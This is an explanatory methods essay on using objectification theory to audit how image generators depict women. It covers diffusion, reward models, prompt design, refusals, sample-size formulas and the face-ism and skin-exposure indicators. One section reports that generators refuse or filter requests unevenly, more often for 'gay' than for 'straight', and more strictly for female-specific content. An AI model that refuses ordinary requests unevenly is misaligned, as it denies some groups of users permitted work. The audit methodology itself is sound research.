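# Objectification theory as a framework for auditing how image generators depict women's bodies

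## What objectification theory says and how image generators make pictures of women

Objectification theory is a psychological account of what happens to girls and women who grow up in a culture that treats them as bodies for others to look at and use. Barbara Fredrickson and Tomi-Ann Roberts proposed it in *Objectification Theory* (1997) to help explain why depression, sexual dysfunction and eating disorders are more common among women than men. They wrote about real women and about advertisements, films and photographs of real women.

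Image generators, such as Stable Diffusion, DALL·E 3 and Ideogram, are AI models that make or edit pictures in response to a written request. Some researchers audit these models by sending them many requests and measuring the pictures that come back. Several of these researchers have used objectification theory to describe how the pictures present women's bodies. It is not obvious that the theory applies, since most of the women in these pictures do not exist.

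### The definition and the three arenas

Fredrickson and Roberts define sexual objectification as treating a woman as a body, or a collection of body parts, valued mainly for its use to others. The idea is older than their theory. *Objectification Theory and Psychology of Women* (Moradi and Huang, 2008), a review of the theory's first ten years, begins with the philosopher Sandra Bartky. In her account, someone objectifies a woman by separating her sexual parts or functions from the rest of her and either reducing them to instruments or regarding them as if they could represent her. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum's broader definition covers seven ways of treating a person as a thing.

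The definition concerns how people treat and value a woman, so bare skin is neither necessary nor sufficient for objectification. A sports photograph of a swimmer in mid-stroke shows a lot of skin but may present her as an athlete, and a colleague can stare at a fully dressed woman's chest while talking to her. *The Evaluative Process Model of Objectification* (Sáez, Riemer and colleagues, 2025) points out that women of all ages, shapes and sizes report such treatment, although research on people who objectify has focused almost entirely on young, conventionally attractive women as targets. A separate term, sexualization, is therefore useful for the visible emphasis on sexual appeal in a picture through exposure, pose and framing. Sexualization in this sense is a sign of objectification, but usage varies. The encyclopedia entry *Objectification theory, self-objectification, and body image*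 (Calogero, 2012) uses the word for any appropriation of a person's sexuality by someone else and counts sexual objectification as one type of it.

Objectification ranges from remarks and whistles to harassment and rape. Fredrickson and Roberts focused mostly on its mildest and most common form, the gaze, which means looking at a body in a way that inspects or evaluates it. They said it occurs in three settings.

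The first is actual encounters between people. Bartky's example, which Sáez and colleagues reprint, is of a young woman interviewed for a post teaching philosophy. The head of the department stared at her breasts for most of the interview. She felt humiliated, performed badly and did not get the job. Calogero's everyday examples include honking a car horn at a woman in the street and photographing women's bodies with a phone.

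The second arena is visual media that depict encounters. In a perfume advertisement, for example, a man might look intently at a woman while she looks off to one side. The gaze is between two figures inside the picture, so anyone can see who is looking at whom and whether the other looks back.

The third is visual media that spotlight bodies and body parts, such as a billboard for jeans that shows a woman from the waist to the knees. The camera's position and the crop put every passer-by in the role of inspecting her, even though nobody in the picture is looking at her. *The Relationship Between Social Power and Sexual Objectification* summarizes Fredrickson and Roberts's evidence for the gaze in real encounters and in media: women report being gazed at more than men do, and visual media tend to emphasize women's bodies but men's heads and faces.

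Many later summaries list only two arenas. Guizzo's doctoral thesis, *How Sexual Objectification Affects Women*, names interpersonal encounters and visual media as the two main contexts. Calogero also counts two and merges the media arenas, saying that media objectify women when they display the female body or parts of it, especially when they present a woman as the object of a man's gaze that she does not return. The merger does little harm for a psychologist who wants to know how much objectifying television a woman has watched.

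The two-arena version causes more trouble when the pictures themselves are the object of study, because the two kinds of gaze it groups under "media" leave different evidence. Suppose a generator produces an office meeting in which every woman wears a buttoned suit and three men are looking at one woman's body while she reads a document. A measure of exposed skin would miss the problem, which is visible only in where the men are looking. An auditor will find this kind of evidence only by asking for pictures with several people in them. In a picture of a headless torso, there are no eyes to follow, and the evidence is in the crop. An auditor using the two-arena version can easily test one woman per picture, score her clothing and pose, and believe that this has covered "media".

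### From the gaze to ill health

The rest of the theory describes a causal chain that starts with repetition. A single stare or billboard does little, but over years girls and women encounter many, and they learn that other people will judge them by how they look.

The next link is self-objectification, in which a woman comes to see herself mainly as an observer would see her body. She asks "How do I look?" before "How do I feel?" or "What can I do?" *Women's Bodies*, a textbook chapter, quotes the art critic John Berger's 1972 observation that "women watch themselves being looked at". Calogero warns against confusing self-objectification with vanity or dislike of one's body. It is closer to a strategy that a woman uses, rarely consciously, to anticipate how others will treat her and gain a little control over it.

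Psychologists distinguish a lasting form of self-objectification, usually called "trait", from a momentary form, usually called "state". Kahalon, Shnabel and Becker (2018), in *Experimental Studies on State Self-Objectification*, describe the lasting form as chronic preoccupation with appearance across situations, and the momentary form as awareness of an actual or imagined observer in a particular situation, such as after a catcall. Moradi and Huang avoid the word "trait" because it makes self-objectification sound innate and fixed, whereas the theory holds that a woman's surroundings produce and sustain it.

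Self-objectification shows itself in body monitoring, the habit of checking one's outward appearance. Four things follow from the checking.

- Shame. A woman measures her body against a cultural ideal and feels that she has failed to meet it. Since few bodies meet the ideal, the occasions are many.
- Anxiety. She does not know when or how someone will next evaluate her body. Fredrickson and Roberts included anxiety about safety as well as about appearance, since sexual attention can precede assault.
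- Fewer absorbing experiences. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi used the word "flow" for moments of complete absorption in a demanding activity. A person who keeps part of her attention on how she looks has less of it for a piece of music or a mathematical problem.
- Weaker awareness of bodily states. With her attention on the outside of the body, she is slower to notice hunger, fatigue or sexual arousal.

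As these experiences accumulate, they raise the risk of depression, sexual dysfunction and disordered eating, which is the last step in the chain. Calogero describes a route to each. Shame and anxiety are hard to relieve, and a woman who also has fewer pleasures to offset them is more likely to become depressed. Monitoring one's body during sex breaks the concentration that orgasm requires. Disordered eating can be a response to powerlessness, since a woman who cannot control how others look at her may try to control what they see. Harassment and assault can also cause depression directly, even if they don't change how a woman sees herself. Kahalon and colleagues note that, according to the theory, these risks intensify in early adolescence and lessen in late middle age, as women enter and leave the years in which others scrutinize them most.

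The evidence is much stronger for some links than for others. Body shame has the most consistent support, both as a result of self-objectification and as a step towards disordered eating. Calogero found mixed support or none for flow and bodily awareness as steps towards disordered eating, and no published research on anxiety about safety. Six years later, Kahalon and colleagues reported that experiments had still hardly examined those three outcomes. In the best known of these experiments, women tried on a swimsuit in front of a mirror. The start of the chain also went largely untested for a long time. Guizzo observed that very few researchers had exposed women to objectifying experiences under controlled conditions and measured the effects. Anyone who cites the theory as proof that a kind of picture causes eating disorders is therefore relying on several links, some of them weakly supported.

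All of this assumes three roles: someone who looks, someone who is looked at, and a woman who learns from it. In Bartky's interview, the chairman looks and the candidate fills the other two roles. In an advertisement, different people fill each role. The photographer and the public look, the model is looked at, and a girl who sees the poster on her way to school learns from it. The theory allows for this. *Sexualizing Media Use and Self-Objectification*, a meta-analysis, describes girls and women as learning from the objectification they observe as well as from what they experience themselves.

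In objectification theory, the person looking does not have to be present. *Brains over beauty* quotes Fredrickson and Roberts as saying that the gaze may be "real or imagined, present or anticipated", and cites an experiment in which women reported more body shame and appearance anxiety when they merely expected to meet a man. The theory is flexible about who looks and when, but less so about who is looked at, because Fredrickson and Roberts wrote as if there were always a real person on display. In a generated picture of an invented woman, there may be no such person.

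### How an image generator makes a picture

Image generators learn from captioned pictures, which developers collect from the web. LAION-5B, the open collection that the makers of Stable Diffusion drew on for training data, lists more than five billion pictures, each paired with the text that accompanied it online. Such collections include stock photographs, advertisements, celebrity portraits, film stills and pornography. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2023 study that found hundreds of images of child sexual abuse in an openly available collection that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other well-known models.

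Developers then filter the collection. Some filters remove sexual material, and others keep the pictures that a scoring program rates as attractive. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) audits one such program, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor. The paper concludes that aesthetic scoring may worsen the harms of sexual imagery if it makes pictures of women more likely to enter the training data. It also notes that outsiders cannot see whether the makers of closed models use this predictor, and that the link between aesthetic filtering and sexual output still needs research.

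To connect words with pictures, the generator also uses a text encoder, which turns a request into a list of numbers. The best-known text encoder is part of CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million captioned pictures. CLIP has one network for text and one for images. Training adjusts both networks on batches of captioned pictures, so that a picture and its own caption get similar numbers while mismatched pairs get dissimilar ones. The numbers for "woman" therefore come to reflect whatever tended to appear in pictures whose captions contained the word, rather than a definition that someone supplied.

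Most generators make the picture itself by removing noise, a method called diffusion. In training, the developers take a real picture x₀ and mix it with random static ε:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The number aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises, so at small t the picture has a slight grain and at large t only static remains. A neural network receives the noisy picture, the value of t and the encoded caption, and is trained to predict the static. After very many training examples, it can do this for any mixture. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure static, has the network predict the static in it, removes a little, and repeats, typically for 20 to 50 steps. The early steps settle the layout and the later ones fill in detail. Different starting static gives a different picture for the same request, and users can fix the starting static by setting a number called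 the seed.

One adjustment matters for how closely the picture follows the words. At each step the program makes two noise estimates, one with the request (ε_request) and one without it (ε_blank), and exaggerates the difference:

ε_used = ε_blank + w · (ε_request − ε_blank)

When w is above 1, the picture moves further towards whatever the model associates with the request. Users of Stable Diffusion have commonly set w to about 7. Among newer systems, Stable Diffusion 3.5 combines several text encoders and follows a straighter path from static to picture, while some commercial systems build pictures piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence.

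A plain request can reveal a lot about an image generator because the prompt leaves so many details open. "A photo of a woman reading" asks for nothing sexual, and it does not specify the woman's age, clothes, posture or distance from the camera. The model fills these in from associations it learned. If two prompts differ only in saying "man" or "woman", any consistent difference in neckline or crop comes from the model or the software around it, because the user did not ask for one.

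That surrounding software can include a reward model, which scores finished pictures. To train one, developers show people pairs of pictures made from the same request and ask which they prefer. The model learns to give each picture a score r, so that the probability that people prefer picture A to picture B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. Developers use the scores to choose the highest-scoring of several candidates or to train the generator further. If the people who compared the pictures preferred women in tighter clothes, the scores will reflect that preference.

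Image generators can filter both requests and finished pictures. A request filter blocks or rewrites some requests before the model generates a picture, and in some commercial products a language model expands every request into a longer description that the user may never see. An output filter checks the finished picture, usually with an NSFW ("not safe for work") classifier, a program that scores how sexual or explicit a picture is. When the filter in Stable Diffusion classifies a picture as too explicit, it returns a black image and a warning. Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, received these black images when they asked for women from Latin American countries, in requests with no sexual content. An auditor can infer from a black image that the model produced a picture its own filter classified as too explicit. With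 a closed product, outsiders see only what remains after every stage, and they cannot determine from the pictures alone which stage was responsible.

### Why auditors took up the theory

The older way to test an image generator for gender bias is to count the men and women in its pictures. *The Digital Mirror* (2025), for example, audits DALL·E 3 and Ideogram for stereotypes in pictures of professions, and uses regional employment statistics to judge their accuracy. Such a count has a clear unit, the apparent gender of the person shown, and a benchmark outside the pictures.

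Counting how many women appear in a role does not measure how they are depicted. Suppose half of a generator's engineers are women, but each of them stands with her hips towards the camera and her blouse open while the male engineers bend over a machine. The count would still be perfectly balanced. Another generator might make every nurse a woman and show all of them fully clothed, from the shoulders up, talking to patients. These pictures would fully match the stereotype that nurses are women but show little sign of objectification.

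Auditors came across objectification in their own results. When Ghosh and Caliskan compared nationalities, the pictures of American and European women were mostly headshots, while those of Latin American, Mexican, Indian and Egyptian women accentuated breasts and hips. Counting the men and women in the pictures would not reveal that difference. Ghosh and Caliskan used objectification theory's term for it, the reduction of a woman to sexual body parts. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026), too, the researchers first noticed how often bare skin recurred in generated pictures of women, then ran an NSFW classifier over the uncropped pictures to compare rates by gender and race. The classifier measures explicitness, which is one sign of objectification, but it cannot detect others, such as a stare.

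Auditors who count how many pictures of engineers show women can check the result against employment statistics, but there is no such benchmark for how many pictures of women should stop at the neck. Auditing for objectification therefore requires other comparisons, most simply with pictures of men made from matching requests. It also relies more on judgment, so it matters who does the judging. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025) justifies its choice of survey participants partly on the grounds that perceptions of objectification and sexualization depend on a person's lived experience.

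Another attraction of the theory is that it connects pictures with harm. Some harm is clear without the theory because the pictures target real people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that intimate imagery made with AI and without consent overwhelmingly targets women and girls, and mentions schools that have reported students using "nudify" apps on classmates, most of them female. The case is less direct for pictures of invented women, and there auditors have relied on the theory's causal chain, sometimes too heavily. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024), a survey of the field, cites the 1997 article as confirming that objectification harms its target, notes that training data contains sexist material, and concludes that AI models therefore cause the same negative effects. But the 1997 article proposed the chain, and other people tested parts of it later. It would also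 take a study of viewers, not just evidence of sexist training data, to establish what a viewer of the output will feel.

Calogero also notes that the theory takes the objectification of women as given and tries to explain its consequences for them, not its causes. An auditor who finds that a generator shows women undressed more often than men can use the theory to argue that the finding matters, but has to look for the cause in the captions, the text encoder, the reward model and the filters.

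## Choosing the questions, prompts and sample for an audit

An auditor should first decide what the audit has to establish, because that determines which prompts to send and how many pictures to collect. Claims about image generators and objectification can concern the pictures, a person depicted in them, the people who see them, or women as a group, and each kind of claim needs different evidence.

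### Four kinds of claim

An auditor can make a claim about the pictures themselves, such as that a generator shows bare midriffs in 20% of its pictures of women and 10% of its pictures of men. To test it, the auditor needs pictures made from matched prompts, which are identical except for one attribute, and a reliable way to score them. The truth of the claim doesn't depend on whether anyone else sees the pictures.

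A claim about a depicted person is about someone real. If a man uploads a photograph of a colleague and the generator returns a picture of her in underwear, the evidence would include both pictures, whether she agreed to the edit, and her own account of it. *My Physical Appearance at the Center of Others' Concerns* quotes Fredrickson and Roberts's definition of sexual objectification as "the experience of being treated as a body". Her account matters under that definition because scoring the picture can't measure her experience.

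An audit that makes claims about viewers has to study viewers. *Brains over beauty* is an experiment on how objectification affects women's performance on cognitive tasks, and *Sexualizing Media Use and Self-Objectification* pools research on people who use sexualizing media. An auditor could run a similar experiment by randomly assigning people to see sexualized or unsexualized generated pictures, then measuring how they think about their own bodies. Ratings of how sexualized a picture looks describe the picture and give little evidence of how it affected the raters.

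Claims about women as a group are the hardest to support, because they depend on how many people see such pictures, how often, and what changes as a result. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* recounts research in Fiji, where eating disorders became more common among adolescent girls after television arrived on the largest island in the mid-1990s. Research like this is closer to the evidence needed, although a before-and-after comparison can't rule out that other changes in those years caused the increase.

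Generating and scoring pictures provides evidence only about the pictures. Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, present a diagram that leads from training data to a generator's output, then to viewers, and back to training data as people share new pictures. They measured only the output. They found that faces took up less of the frame in pictures of women than of men, and wrote that this "may contribute to an objectification of women". *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) makes a stronger claim. It analyses popular model adapters, which are add-ons that users make to steer a generator towards a particular person or style, and argues that the objectification in them contributes to a culture that marginalizes women and may deter them from taking part in the platform. The adapters are good evidence of what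 users make, but finding out whether they deter women would require studying women who left the platform or never joined.

### Turning the three arenas into questions

No published audit appears to cover all three arenas in objectification theory, but an auditor could build one from existing methods.

| Arena | What to request | Question | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual encounters between people | Edits of photographs of real people, such as "change her clothes to summer clothes" | Does the edit expose or reshape the woman's body more than the request requires? | The same edits to photographs of men |
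| Media that depict encounters | Scenes with several people, such as "a woman giving a talk to three men" | Do other figures stare at the woman's body, and does she look back? | The same scene with the genders swapped |
| Media that spotlight bodies | Single figures, such as "a woman waiting for a bus" | Do clothing, pose and crop emphasize her body or parts of it? | The same request for a man |

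Edits of real photographs belong with actual encounters, though only loosely, because one person is doing something to another person's likeness even if the two never meet. Only these edits necessarily involve a real woman.

Testing such edits could itself harm the people in the photographs. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) asked commercial generators to make people look, for example, Hispanic and gay. All their main analyses started from 1,002 AI-generated faces, because they did not want to encourage such requests for real people. An objectification audit could also use synthetic photographs. It would then show how the generator handles a photograph of a woman, but it could not support a claim about a depicted person, because the woman would not be real.

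### Wording the prompts

Neutral prompts, which name a person and perhaps an activity but ask for nothing sexual, test what a generator adds unasked. To test what people actually get, auditors can use prompts from real users. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes two sources of user prompts: DiffusionDB, a collection of anonymous users' prompts, and Pick-a-Pic, which pairs users' prompts with the pictures they preferred. Auditors should report results for neutral and user prompts separately, because a bikini that a user asked for is not evidence of the model's default. User prompts are also harder to match across genders, since "a man in a bikini" is a much stranger request than "a woman in a bikini".

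Neutral prompts that seem interchangeable can produce very different pictures. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, sent four phrases to two commercial generators, 400 times each. With GPT Image 1.5, 99.2% of the pictures for "a human being" showed men, compared with 63.7% for "a person" and 27.5% for "someone". An auditor who had tested only one of these phrases would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the others.

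An objectification audit can avoid uncertainty about gender by naming it in the prompt. In *Auditing Gender Presentation Differences in Text-to-Image Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) began every prompt with "A woman" or "A man", so nobody had to guess a figure's gender from its appearance. They added one of 16 contexts, such as "sitting at a table" or "riding a horse", which they found by drawing captions at random from a large collection of photographs and filtering them by hand for variety. Choosing contexts this way leaves an auditor less room to pick scenes that will produce the expected result.

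Words about framing also affect the results. Weinmann and colleagues asked for a "color portrait photograph". How much of the frame the face filled differed between men and women in pictures from DALL·E 3 and Midjourney, but not in those from Stable Diffusion, which apparently interpreted "portrait" narrowly. An auditor interested in cropping should therefore not specify the framing. For a study of clothing, it is better to ask for a full-body photograph so that the clothes are always visible.

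An audit needs to balance the adjectives in its prompts across genders. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* used 1,496 basic prompts, divided equally among men, women and non-binary people and balanced between positive, negative and neutral descriptions. Raters considered the pictures from negative descriptions more explicit, whatever the gender. If an auditor had asked for "tired" women and "cheerful" men, this effect would have looked like a gender difference.

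Auditors can vary other attributes besides gender. Ghosh and Caliskan combined four descriptions (person, man, woman and person of nonbinary gender) with 34 locations: 27 countries, six continents and no location at all. With these 136 prompts, they found that Stable Diffusion sexualized women from some countries far more than others. They wrote "a person from Asia" rather than "an Asian person" because the latter could refer to ethnicity instead of place. To test ethnicity, an auditor can name it directly, as Abdel Magid and colleagues did in "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone".

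If a generator depicts women as younger than men, age may partly explain differences in their clothing, which is easy to overlook. An auditor can separate the effects of age and gender by using some prompts that leave age open and others that specify it, such as "a 45-year-old woman". Every specified age should be well above 18, so that the audit does not produce sexualized pictures of children.

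The prompts should cover contexts that justify bare skin, such as a beach, and contexts that do not, such as an office. *Gender and Media Representations* warns against treating sexual content as objectifying in itself, and the same caution applies to swimwear on a beach. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a generator shows a lot of skin in 70% of its beach pictures of women and 80% of its beach pictures of men, because the men are in swimming trunks. In office pictures, the rates are 14% for women and 2% for men. With equal numbers of beach and office pictures, the overall rates are almost the same, at 42% for women and 41% for men, even though women in the office pictures are seven times as likely as men to show a lot of skin. The auditor should therefore report each context separately and say in advance which ones matter most.

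It's also useful to test whether users can override a default. For *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote three versions of each scene: one neutral, one asking for a stereotype and one asking for its opposite. In scenes where the open model Qwen-Image always drew the stereotype by default, it followed 97% of requests for the stereotype but only 54% of requests for the opposite. An objectification audit could compare "a woman at a desk" with "a woman in a low-cut top at a desk" and "a woman in a buttoned suit at a desk". If the last request often fails, users cannot easily avoid the default by writing better prompts.

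### Seeds, hidden rewriting and updates

With an open model, an auditor can set the seed, the number that determines the random static a picture starts from, so that others can reproduce the picture using the same software and settings. Ghosh and Caliskan chose not to fix a seed because the public version of Stable Diffusion picks a new one for every request, and they wanted to see what ordinary users see. A list of randomly chosen seeds gives the same variety, and the auditor can publish it. Using the same list for women and men also produces pairs of pictures that started from identical static.

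Closed systems may not let auditors set the seed. *CuRe* (2025), a study of cultural gaps in image generators, notes that DALL-E 3 has no seed setting and describes writing a seed into the prompt as a workaround. Auditors of such systems have to keep every picture and rely on large samples, since nobody can recreate a particular result on demand.

Hidden prompt rewriting also complicates audits of commercial systems. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, studied this rewriting in three such systems. Users usually cannot switch it off, and people using the websites cannot read the rewritten text, though developers using a programming interface can. Urman and colleagues gave both the original and rewritten prompts to two open image models that do not rewrite prompts, and found that the rewriting itself introduced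 cultural stereotypes.

Prompt rewriting is a particular problem for matched prompts. An auditor might send "a woman at a desk" and "a man at a desk", which a language model could expand into "a graceful young woman in a fitted blouse" and "a focused man reviewing documents". The pictures would still be a fair test of the whole product, but not of the image model. Auditors should save the rewritten prompt with each picture or, if they can't see it, make claims only about the product.

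Companies update their systems without much notice, so auditors should also record when they generated each picture. Weinmann and colleagues collected half of their 1,344 pictures in early March 2025 and the other half four weeks later, which made it less likely that a brief fluctuation explained their findings. Auditors should send the prompts in random order, because if they sent all the requests for women on Monday and all those for men on Thursday, the effect of an update on Wednesday could look like a gender difference.

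### Recording refusals and blocked pictures

Image generators do not return a picture for every request. In *CuRe*, DALL-E 3 produced pictures for 94.75% of requests about architecture but only 33.5% of those about people. Dai and colleagues found that Nano Banana 2, a Google model, returned no picture for 21.2% of neutral requests, mostly ones about race, religion and profession. Its average stereotype score was the lowest of the four models they compared, but that score covers a different set of prompts from the other models' scores.

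Refusals may also depend on who is in the picture. Datta and colleagues sent each edit request up to five times. They found that an OpenAI model refused more often when the request mentioned "gay" than when it mentioned "straight", and that it sometimes refused a request it accepted on another try. Balestri cites earlier work in which AI systems moderated female-specific content more strictly than male-specific content. A difference in refusals, such as a generator drawing a man on a beach but not a woman, is itself an audit result.

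Missing pictures can also distort the rates calculated from the remaining ones. For three Latin American nationalities, Stable Diffusion's filter blocked 17 of the 150 pictures of women that Ghosh and Caliskan requested, and they point out that the average sexualization scores would have been higher without the blocking. An auditor can show how much the missing pictures might matter by calculating the rate twice. Suppose 100 requests for women produce 80 pictures, 12 of them sexualized, and the filter blocks the other 20. The rate among the visible pictures is 15%, but the rate for all 100 would be 12% if none of the blocked pictures were sexualized and 32% if all of them were. If 100 requests for men produce 98 pictures, 8 of them sexualized, the range is 8% to 10%.

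Filters make mistakes, so the true rate for women could be anywhere in the wider range. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* acknowledges that NSFW classifiers tend to flag women more than men, so some blocked pictures may have been harmless. This calculation also applies only when the system made a picture and then withheld it. If the system rejected the request at the start, there is no picture to classify, and the auditor should count the refusal separately.

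Retrying a refused prompt changes the sample, because any picture it produces has passed the filter. Urman and colleagues retried each refused prompt up to five times and recorded it as blocked if every retry failed. Auditors should apply the same retry limit to prompts for men and women, and report the result of the first attempt.

Auditors need similar care when they discard pictures themselves. Weinmann and colleagues replaced 59 Midjourney pictures because the face was missing or partly hidden. That was sensible in a study of faces, but in an objectification audit the same rule would exclude pictures of headless bodies, which are some of the most relevant evidence.

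### How many pictures and how many prompts

The number of pictures depends on the size of the difference that the auditor wants to be able to detect. Suppose a generator sexualizes 20% of its pictures of women and 10% of its pictures of men. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference (80% power) and, if there were really no difference, only a 5% chance of reporting one. The number of independent pictures needed in each group is approximately

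n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. With p₁ = 0.2 and p₂ = 0.1, this gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.09) / 0.01 = 196 pictures per group.

But pictures from the same prompt are not independent. Fifty pictures of "a woman giving a lecture" will resemble one another more than fifty pictures from fifty different prompts, so each additional one provides less new information. Statisticians describe this resemblance with a within-prompt correlation, ρ, which is 0 if pictures from the same prompt are no more alike than any others and 1 if they all get the same score. For m pictures per prompt, the auditor has to multiply the sample by the design effect:

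design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 50 pictures per prompt and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. The auditor now needs about 1,160 pictures per group, or 24 prompts. Using more prompts and fewer pictures of each is much more efficient:

| Pictures per prompt | Design effect | Prompts per group | Pictures per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.9 | 24 | 1,200 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 38 | 380 |
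| 5 | 1.4 | 55 | 275 |

The correlation can be much higher than 0.1. In Balestri's results for GPT Image 1.5, the share of men varied so much between the four phrases that the within-prompt correlation for gender is roughly 0.45, although four phrases are too few to estimate it well. With 400 pictures per phrase, the design effect is about 180, so the 1,600 pictures contain about as much information on neutral prompts in general as nine independent pictures would. This matters only when an auditor wants to generalize to untested prompts, because 400 pictures per phrase are enough to describe those four phrases precisely.

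If every context appears once with "woman" and once with "man", some of the variation between contexts cancels out, so the calculation above will usually overstate the number of prompts needed. Making many comparisons increases the number of pictures needed, because an auditor who tests ten nationalities separately has ten chances of a false alarm. A simple correction is to divide the 5% significance level by ten, which raises the basic requirement from 196 pictures per group to about 333 per group for each nationality.

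### Preregistration and the protection of coders

Auditors make many decisions that could change the result, such as which contexts to include, what counts as sexualized and how to handle refusals. They can preregister these decisions by publishing a dated plan before collecting data. The plan should name the main comparison and the number of pictures, so that the auditor can't keep generating pictures until a difference appears.

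Weinmann and colleagues preregistered their audit, predicting that requests for a "person" would mostly produce men, but 141 of the 192 pictures showed women. They also planned to record whether each figure was smiling, but every figure from DALL·E 3 smiled and almost none from Midjourney did. They measured the curve of the lips instead, and explained the change. A small pilot can catch such problems earlier. In their pilot, Datta and colleagues found that generators sometimes added a romantic partner or a rainbow flag to indicate sexual orientation, so they changed the prompt to prevent it. Pilot pictures should not count towards the main results.

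If auditors choose prompts because the pictures were striking, their results may not hold for other prompts. Dai and colleagues started with 4,705 scenes and kept the 1,831 in which Qwen-Image's neutral pictures leaned towards a stereotype. Their finding that 52% of neutral pictures showed the stereotype therefore applies only to the scenes they kept. When they made new pictures for 300 of those scenes, 61% leaned towards the stereotype again. An auditor who notices something unexpected, as Ghosh and Caliskan did with sexualization, can also test it with new pictures and, preferably, new prompts.

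The plan should also cover the coders who view the pictures. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, 22% of the generated pictures contained explicit content, although the researchers had not tried to bypass the models' safety training. Coders need to know about this risk before they agree to take part, and should be able to skip a picture or stop without losing pay. An NSFW classifier can flag likely explicit pictures beforehand, so that the audit team can blur them at first and make sure no coder sees hundreds of them in a day.

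Abdel Magid and colleagues cite research that found child sexual abuse material in the Pick-a-Pic dataset, so an auditor who wants to use its prompts should download only the text and remove any prompts that refer to minors. If a generated picture appears to sexualize a child, coders should stop and follow a reporting procedure that the auditor has agreed with a lawyer in advance. They should not send the picture to a colleague for a second opinion.

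Publishing an audit's sexualized pictures can spread them further. Ghosh and Caliskan blurred the most sexualized examples in their paper to avoid adding to the data that future models learn from, though they also made their image datasets public. For an open model, an auditor can publish the prompts, seeds, settings and scores so that other researchers can regenerate the pictures they need to check.

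## Measuring how a picture of one woman presents her body

When a picture shows a woman alone, nobody else in it can stare at her, so any evidence of objectification is in the crop, her clothes, her pose and the camera position. Auditors turn these into indicators, which are features they can count or rate as signs of objectification. Psychologists and sociologists developed most of the indicators for magazines, advertisements and paintings, so some of the rules need changing for generated pictures.

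### Cropping and the face-ism index

Dane Archer and three colleagues introduced the face-ism index in 1983. They used the word "face-ism" for the tendency of pictures to give more prominence to men's faces than to women's. The index is a ratio of two lengths:

face-ism index = (top of head to chin) / (top of head to lowest visible part of the body)

Suppose a picture shows a woman from her head to the middle of her thighs. Her head is 220 pixels high and her visible body, including the head, is 1,000 pixels high, so her index is 220/1000 = 0.22. Another picture shows a man from his head to his collarbones. His head is 600 pixels high and his visible body, including the head, is 750 pixels high, so his index is 600/750 = 0.80. The index is 0 if no face is visible and 1 if only the face is visible. Cheek (2016) points out in *Face-ism and Objectification in Mainstream and LGBT Magazines* that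 the index compares the face with the body, not with the whole photograph, so the amount of background doesn't affect it.

Measuring the two lengths takes little judgment. In *Revealing faces*, Čuš Babič, Ropert and Musil (2018) measured 2,754 Instagram selfies. They rotated the photograph to make the body upright if the person was leaning, and the coder estimated the position of the edge of the head if a hat or beard hid it. A second coder measured 60 of the selfies and got almost identical results.

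Experiments on how people judge faces and bodies link face prominence to objectification. Archer and colleagues showed people photographs of the same individuals with more or less of the body visible, and viewers judged them more intelligent and ambitious when the face was more prominent. Cheek also cites later experiments in which observers attributed less mental activity and morality to people with less prominent faces. But Čuš Babič and colleagues describe the evidence on perceived intelligence as inconclusive, because other researchers did not find the effect.

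Archer's rules for choosing pictures exclude any with a "co-subject", such as an animal or a car, and any that aim to show a movement or part of the body, such as photographs of athletes or clothes models. The rules are meant to leave only pictures in which the photographer's choice alone determined the crop. They would exclude many of the pictures in a typical audit, since a picture of "a woman riding a horse" has a co-subject. An auditor who uses matched prompts can relax the co-subject rule, because the matching pictures of men also include a horse.

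An audit should report results for different activities separately. In a study by Matthews that Cheek describes, men's faces were more prominent than women's in pictures of intellectual careers and less prominent in pictures of physical ones, with no difference overall. Age may matter too. *Facial Prominence of Political Candidates* cites some studies in which older women's faces were more prominent than younger women's, and one that found the opposite.

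The index doesn't measure clothing or pose. An adult is about seven and a half heads tall, so a woman standing in a winter coat, shown from head to foot, scores about 0.13. A woman in a bikini, cropped at the waist, scores about 0.33 and so appears less objectified. An average can also hide the most objectifying pictures. If nine pictures score 0.50 and the tenth is a headless torso, the average is 0.45, the same as if all ten had shown slightly more of the body. Auditors should therefore count pictures without a face separately, and record where the frame cuts the body and which part is in the centre.

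### Skin and clothing

The skin-exposure ratio measures how much of the visible person is bare body. Abdel Magid and colleagues calculated it for their audit of reward models with a segmentation program, which labels each pixel of a figure as body skin, face skin, clothing or hair:

skin exposure = body skin / (body skin + face skin + clothing + hair)

Suppose a woman's figure covers 90,000 pixels, of which 18,000 are body skin, 6,000 face skin, 8,000 hair and 58,000 clothing. Her skin exposure is 18,000/90,000 = 0.20. Abdel Magid and colleagues left face skin out of the numerator because portraits would otherwise score highly just for showing a face. They used the ratio alongside an NSFW classifier because the ratio can detect smaller changes, such as a jacket turning into a sleeveless top.

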